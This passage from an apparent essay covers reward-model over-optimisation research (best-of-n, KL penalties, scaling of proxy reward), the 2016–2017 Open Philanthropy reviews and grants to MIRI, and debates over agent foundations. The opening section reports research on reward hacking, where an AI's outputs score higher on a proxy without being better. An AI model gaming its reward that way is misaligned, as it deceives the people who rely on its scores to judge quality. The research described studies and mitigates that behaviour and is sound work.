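The GPT-3 experiments are old, but the problem they measured persists. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that results depend on both the reward model and the optimisation method. A reward model that ranks every reply correctly is the best possible one for best-of-n, but in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one.

Ichihara and Uchibe (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, showed that the penalty some versions of best-of-n add to the proxy score amounts to preparing for the worst case within a range of possible errors in the proxy. One can derive quantilizers similarly, by assuming that the proxy's average error on the base distribution is limited and that the errors fall in the worst possible places.

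In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged best-of-n by how often its reply wins a head-to-head comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under modest conditions on the language model and the reward model. It can still produce reward hacking, where replies score higher without being better, but they proved that a variant of the method eliminates the problem.

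The 2022 study had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

> √(min(log M, K)).

They proved an upper limit of this form in a model where each reply's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, then tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. It implies that K should grow at the same rate as log M, because the data can't support a larger K.

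The formula also implies that data has sharply diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the upper limit on the gain from 300,000 comparisons stops rising at a KL divergence of about 13.3. Ten times as much data moves that point to 15.6 and raises the limit by only 8%. The formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it is better at describing how much optimization the data can support than the damage from optimizing too far.

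### Why the names travelled further than the bound

Gao and colleagues gave the classification its own section but only included Taylor's paper in a list, probably in part because the classification is easy to use. A researcher can check a puzzling curve against the four categories in an afternoon, without accepting any view about superintelligence. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) could likewise describe the four categories before turning to case studies of real organisations. Using Taylor's bound requires a base distribution safe enough that a hundred times its expected harm is still acceptable. By the time language-model developers had something like a base distribution, they already had best-of-n and KL penalties.

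Wide use of the classification is also weak evidence of its influence. Aouad and colleagues cite it when they define over-optimisation but don't use its four kinds. Kwa and colleagues use the term "regressional Goodhart" but cite Gao and colleagues for it, not Manheim and Garrabrant. People who study reward models now use the names, but there is no sign in these papers that the names changed how anyone trains a reward model.

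## How reviewers, funders and critics judged the programme

Most of the uses described so far came years after the results themselves, but funders had to judge the programme much sooner. The fullest outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a funder run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016, while deciding how much to give MIRI, it found the work unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised reviews of five recent results.

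### The 2016 reviews

MIRI chose the five, all from roughly the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request it favoured work by newer staff, which would show what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped to write. The five did not include cooperation by proof or reflective oracles. They were:

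- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a logical system that can reason about its own proofs;
- *Inductive Coherence*, about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about learning to predict when the answers may take longer and longer to arrive;
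- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy;
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, wrote outside reviews. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential for the time being. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation of it and each wrote a review. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda related to safer AI.

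The outside reviewers answered questions about each paper's novelty, technical quality and difficulty, and about whether it helped explain how to reason well with limited deduction. Only the advisers had to say whether a paper mattered for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the first three papers in the list.

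| Paper | Outside estimates of what it would take to get similar results | Advisers' view of its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | Under a year, for one of about 20 people in the world | "Fairly typical"; less than usual |
| Inductive Coherence | None given | Average to below average |
| Asymptotic Convergence | A few weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write up; a day or two for a good graduate student | Average to below average |

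The reflection paper, which addresses the agenda's problem of successors, received the most favourable reviews. Its solution resembles the tower of theories from PA to PA+1 and beyond. To approve n generations of successors, a program must assume that n sets of a certain enormous size exist, and each generation uses up one. The outside reviewer called the solution an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried it on an actual self-updating program. Both advisers doubted that the problem would arise in practice. One expected that a system reasoning with probabilities could learn to trust itself from evidence of its own reliability, much as people do.

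Reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" asked why anyone should want the properties it guarantees. They also objected that the algorithm was extremely slow, and that a user who stopped it early couldn't tell how good its probabilities were. An adviser added that the guarantees were about strength more than safety, because a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be, and satisfying every guarantee in the limit doesn't prevent it from being confidently wrong today. This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good situations are, but thought it "very possible" that this assessment of MIRI's paper was wrong.

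One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps in the proof. Part of the proof treats a series of predictions as fair bets, but the length of the series seemed to depend on later outcomes. If so, knowing that a bet belongs to the series could reveal something about its outcome, and the bet would no longer be fair. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, then published clarifications confirming that the disputed quantities depend only on earlier observations, and MIRI added these clarifications to the preprint.

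Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the reflection paper, and they disagreed sharply about Kosoy's draft. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

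The advisers agreed most strongly that the work would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario has become much more plausible since 2016, because the most capable systems now all use deep learning.

### Why the grant was half a million dollars

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 for one year. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

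The funder made the grant partly because it was unsure of the assessment. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The funder's other reasons had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had been writing about how to align AI with human values since 2001, it drew people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of the mathematics.

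### MIRI's reply

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. But it replied that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that most of the reviewers hadn't seen.

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that two of the papers each dealt with half of a problem. One made probabilities respect the logical relations between statements, and the other made them reflect observed patterns. The simplest methods for the two halves were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages produced logical induction.

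Soares didn't claim that either paper was compelling on its own, and he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that said a graduate student would need a day or two for the work. He disagreed more with a reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" who wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". He answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions poorly suited to established methods, hoping that some deep problems were easy but neglected.

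He had also sent Open Philanthropy forecasts before seeing any reviews. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a bad reaction from an outside reviewer, 60% of an indifferent one and 20% of a good one. For "Asymptotic Convergence" he gave 35%, 57% and 8%. These forecasts got the general tone right. But he gave the reflection paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the convergence result incorrect. He expected outsiders to like the paper on the grain of truth problem best, with a 40% or higher chance of a good reaction. Open Philanthropy didn't review that paper, and Wyeth and colleagues had to correct its solution in 2025.

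### The 2017 grant and what it shows

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the previous rate and close to the amount Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. It had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth.

The decision came sooner largely because of one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

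On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical that the research was valuable. But the funder now found it more credible that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert can support that claim even if most of the others remain unpersuaded.

The episode shows a weakness in judging theory one paper at a time. A reviewer who saw only "Inductive Coherence" couldn't have known that it was valuable mainly because it conflicted with another paper. But Soares largely agreed with the reviewers about the papers they read, so logical induction doesn't prove those judgments wrong. It also doesn't show that unimpressive theory usually leads to stronger results. MIRI could point to two modest papers that did, but estimating how often this happens would also require counting the ones that didn't.

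The objections about speed and about stopping early also apply to logical induction, but it answered the complaint about arbitrary properties because its properties follow from a single criterion. The new reviewer was therefore impressed by a real improvement in the theory. Nobody had yet used it for anything, and the funder made the larger grant in the hope that someone would.

### Dewey's doubts

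In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own reasons for doubting what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers the agenda's four main problems. Despite many conversations, he had often struggled to get a clear argument for the work, so he wrote down the version he found most convincing. The argument was that advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to correct a system once it is capable enough. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. The safest course is therefore to develop that account first.

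Dewey agreed that existing ideals, such as Solomonoff's predictor, were unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI said. He mainly doubted that a better ideal would apply to the systems people were going to build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

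He also thought that good basic science of AI should have attracted more supporters among AI researchers. He was careful with this argument because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant step forward in philosophy. He put that down to social dynamics and poor communication, but doubted that they also explained the AI researchers' reaction, because the advisers had engaged with the work at length and still weren't convinced.

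His third reason was that another approach looked better. Developers could train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. Such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment to predict that nobody would approve of it killing its user.

Dewey estimated that a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he accounted for other alignment work. He still thought the research deserved some funding because the problem was so large, particularly since few others would fund it. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size.

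Soares replied that early choices in AI design could cause lasting problems, and that theory would help people make them well. He gave the example of the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this small decision was still causing security holes decades later. He suggested that AIXI had had little influence because researchers already used its ingredients, and he pointed to Bayes, Shannon and Turing as better examples of useful basic theory.

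Those precedents are impressive, but Soares chose them knowing they had succeeded. They show that a mathematical ideal can be useful, which Dewey hadn't denied. Dewey had also said he would be most likely to change his mind if someone productively applied a description of this kind to an existing AI system. Dragonevskiy's training of language models against limited traders is a small step in that direction, but it borrows so little from the theory that it is closer to the inspiration Dewey had already allowed for.

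### MIRI's own verdict

Early in 2017, MIRI's leaders moved much of the institute's effort to a separate set of research directions that they preferred. MIRI received the larger grant, largely because of logical induction, in the same year that agent foundations stopped being its main focus.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new research directions that its leaders had been most excited about, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling this work back. In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a summary on the forum LessWrong, Soares wrote that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had enough hope in them to continue.

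This judgement was about the work that had displaced agent foundations, not agent foundations itself, and MIRI continued some of the older research. MIRI singled out two pieces of theory as the most interesting research it had published in 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describes mathematically how an agent and its environment fit together, and Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning when none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right.

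In 2024 MIRI reached a verdict that did cover agent foundations. It stopped expecting alignment research to succeed in time and turned mainly to policy and public communication. Speed had been part of the original case for the work, since Soares and Fallenstein picked these problems partly because they seemed open to immediate progress. On speed, MIRI ended up closer to its 2016 critics than to its own agenda, though running out of time doesn't make the theorems less true or interesting.

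### Parts for an AI, or clearer concepts

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the theory was for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* calls the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field, and collects four arguments for it. One is that clearer concepts would help developers predict and fix problems in whatever systems they build, and that exact equations may be unnecessary. Another is that the theory would become precise enough to build an agent from.

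The 2018 post *My take on agent foundations* defends the first idea. It argues that the criterion is what matters about logical induction, and that the algorithm only shows that something can satisfy it. The post predicts that a well-aligned AI's reasoning would meet the criterion without looking much like the algorithm, and it rejects the idea that an AI would have a decision-theory module and a logical-induction module as a misconception. It also treats the criterion as an exact definition of a reasoner that never gets permanently stuck in a mistake, so one can ask whether any given system qualifies.

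A commenter there agreed about concepts but objected that verifying systems wasn't the point. The commenter compared AI researchers to people trying to build a rocket before anyone had invented calculus. Calculus wouldn't let them prove that every part of the rocket worked, but without it they wouldn't know what they were doing.

Jessica Taylor made a more specific argument, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* described as setting out the key motivations for the research. Taylor distinguished the reasoning that designers deliberately build into a system from the reasoning that emerges inside it. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, understood how it searched through possible moves and how it was trained, but not how the trained network calculated which moves to suggest. The worry was that powerful long-range planning would emerge inside a system in the same way, with a goal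 that nobody had chosen. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and have people develop AI based on it. Taylor conceded that the choice of particular topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

This goes beyond clarifying concepts, because it requires AI developers to change how they build systems. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, one version of the agenda, likewise refers to "finding an agent architecture" that will reliably pursue its objectives. So the defence that the work clarified concepts is narrower than MIRI's early ambitions. But that defence predates the failure of those ambitions. Before the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky had already written that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity", and Soares said in the same document that building real AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way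 the goal".

The narrower aim is also easier to achieve. For example, Gao and colleagues used the distinction between four kinds of Goodhart failure to rule out an explanation of their data. The studies that bet against language models' probabilities are evidence against this, because de Finetti's older concept was enough for them.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, offered a different defence in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025). He wrote that the field tries to understand something in the real world using almost entirely mathematical methods, so it is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. People often asked what experiments he planned, but he found it hard to see how any would be relevant. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He thought existing models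 don't show the behaviour he wants to explain.

He compared the field to the theory of computation. Once people had found the right definition of a computer, they could prove a great deal about computers without building one. He thought researchers already knew enough about agents from ordinary life but lacked understanding.

Commenters questioned the comparison with Turing. One pointed out that his 1936 paper answered a problem in pure mathematics, and that his practical work on computers came afterwards. Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history. Another commenter argued that computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical definition, and that nobody had shown that agency was one too. People remember the abstract mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't.

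A third commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes physics at scales that no experiment can reach. The commenter wrote that researchers in both fields mainly fit their theories to the real objects they have, and don't make predictions that anyone could check. The commenter saw the "persistent failure" to connect idealised models with real systems as a reason to doubt that the models were relevant. Even people who like this kind of mathematics tend to count few major results. One enthusiast for algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics behind Solomonoff's predictor, could list only reflective oracles, logical induction and perhaps Infra-Bayesianism.

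Altair's defenders reasonably replied that Einstein's thought experiments and Landauer's limit on the energy cost of computation began as pure reasoning, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critics answered that physicists later tested those ideas. One commenter offered the kind of prediction the critics were asking for, drawn from a neighbouring theory. He thought of language models as rough versions of Solomonoff's predictor, so he had predicted that, without special training, they would be fairly good at predicting sequences generated by random programs. They apparently were. He called the connection to the theory very loose.

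### Whether the defences could fail

A correct theorem only partly answers the charge that the theory is untestable. Claims about idealised programs can turn out to be wrong, as the published answer about DIMCID did, and correcting it also exposed a badly formulated definition. But the critics' complaint is about whether anything similar will happen between two neural networks, and answering that requires studying neural networks, not just proving theorems about DIMCID.

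Yudkowsky's remarks about conceptual progress are harder to test. He expected useful safety techniques to have very simple core ideas, which reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have found themselves. He took difficult-looking proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. He may well be right, but then neither a review calling a paper too easy nor one calling it hard counts for much against it. Soares's numerical forecasts, written down before the reviews arrived, tested MIRI's judgment better.

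One could test the claim about clearer concepts in a similar way. If developers who know the theory were no better than others at foreseeing how a new system will go wrong, that would be evidence against the claim, especially if both groups had written down their predictions first. The comparison with rocketry doesn't help here, because everyone already knows that calculus works.

In reply to his critics, Altair said he was trying to develop a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he would look for ways to apply it once it made strong claims. This was a considerable concession, because he had written in his post that existing models were of no use for experiments. It also made his position easier to test, since such a theory could be wrong in a way that people would notice. But after a little over three years of work he had no such theory yet,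 and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Until he has one, or sets a date for giving up, critics can only object to how long it is taking.
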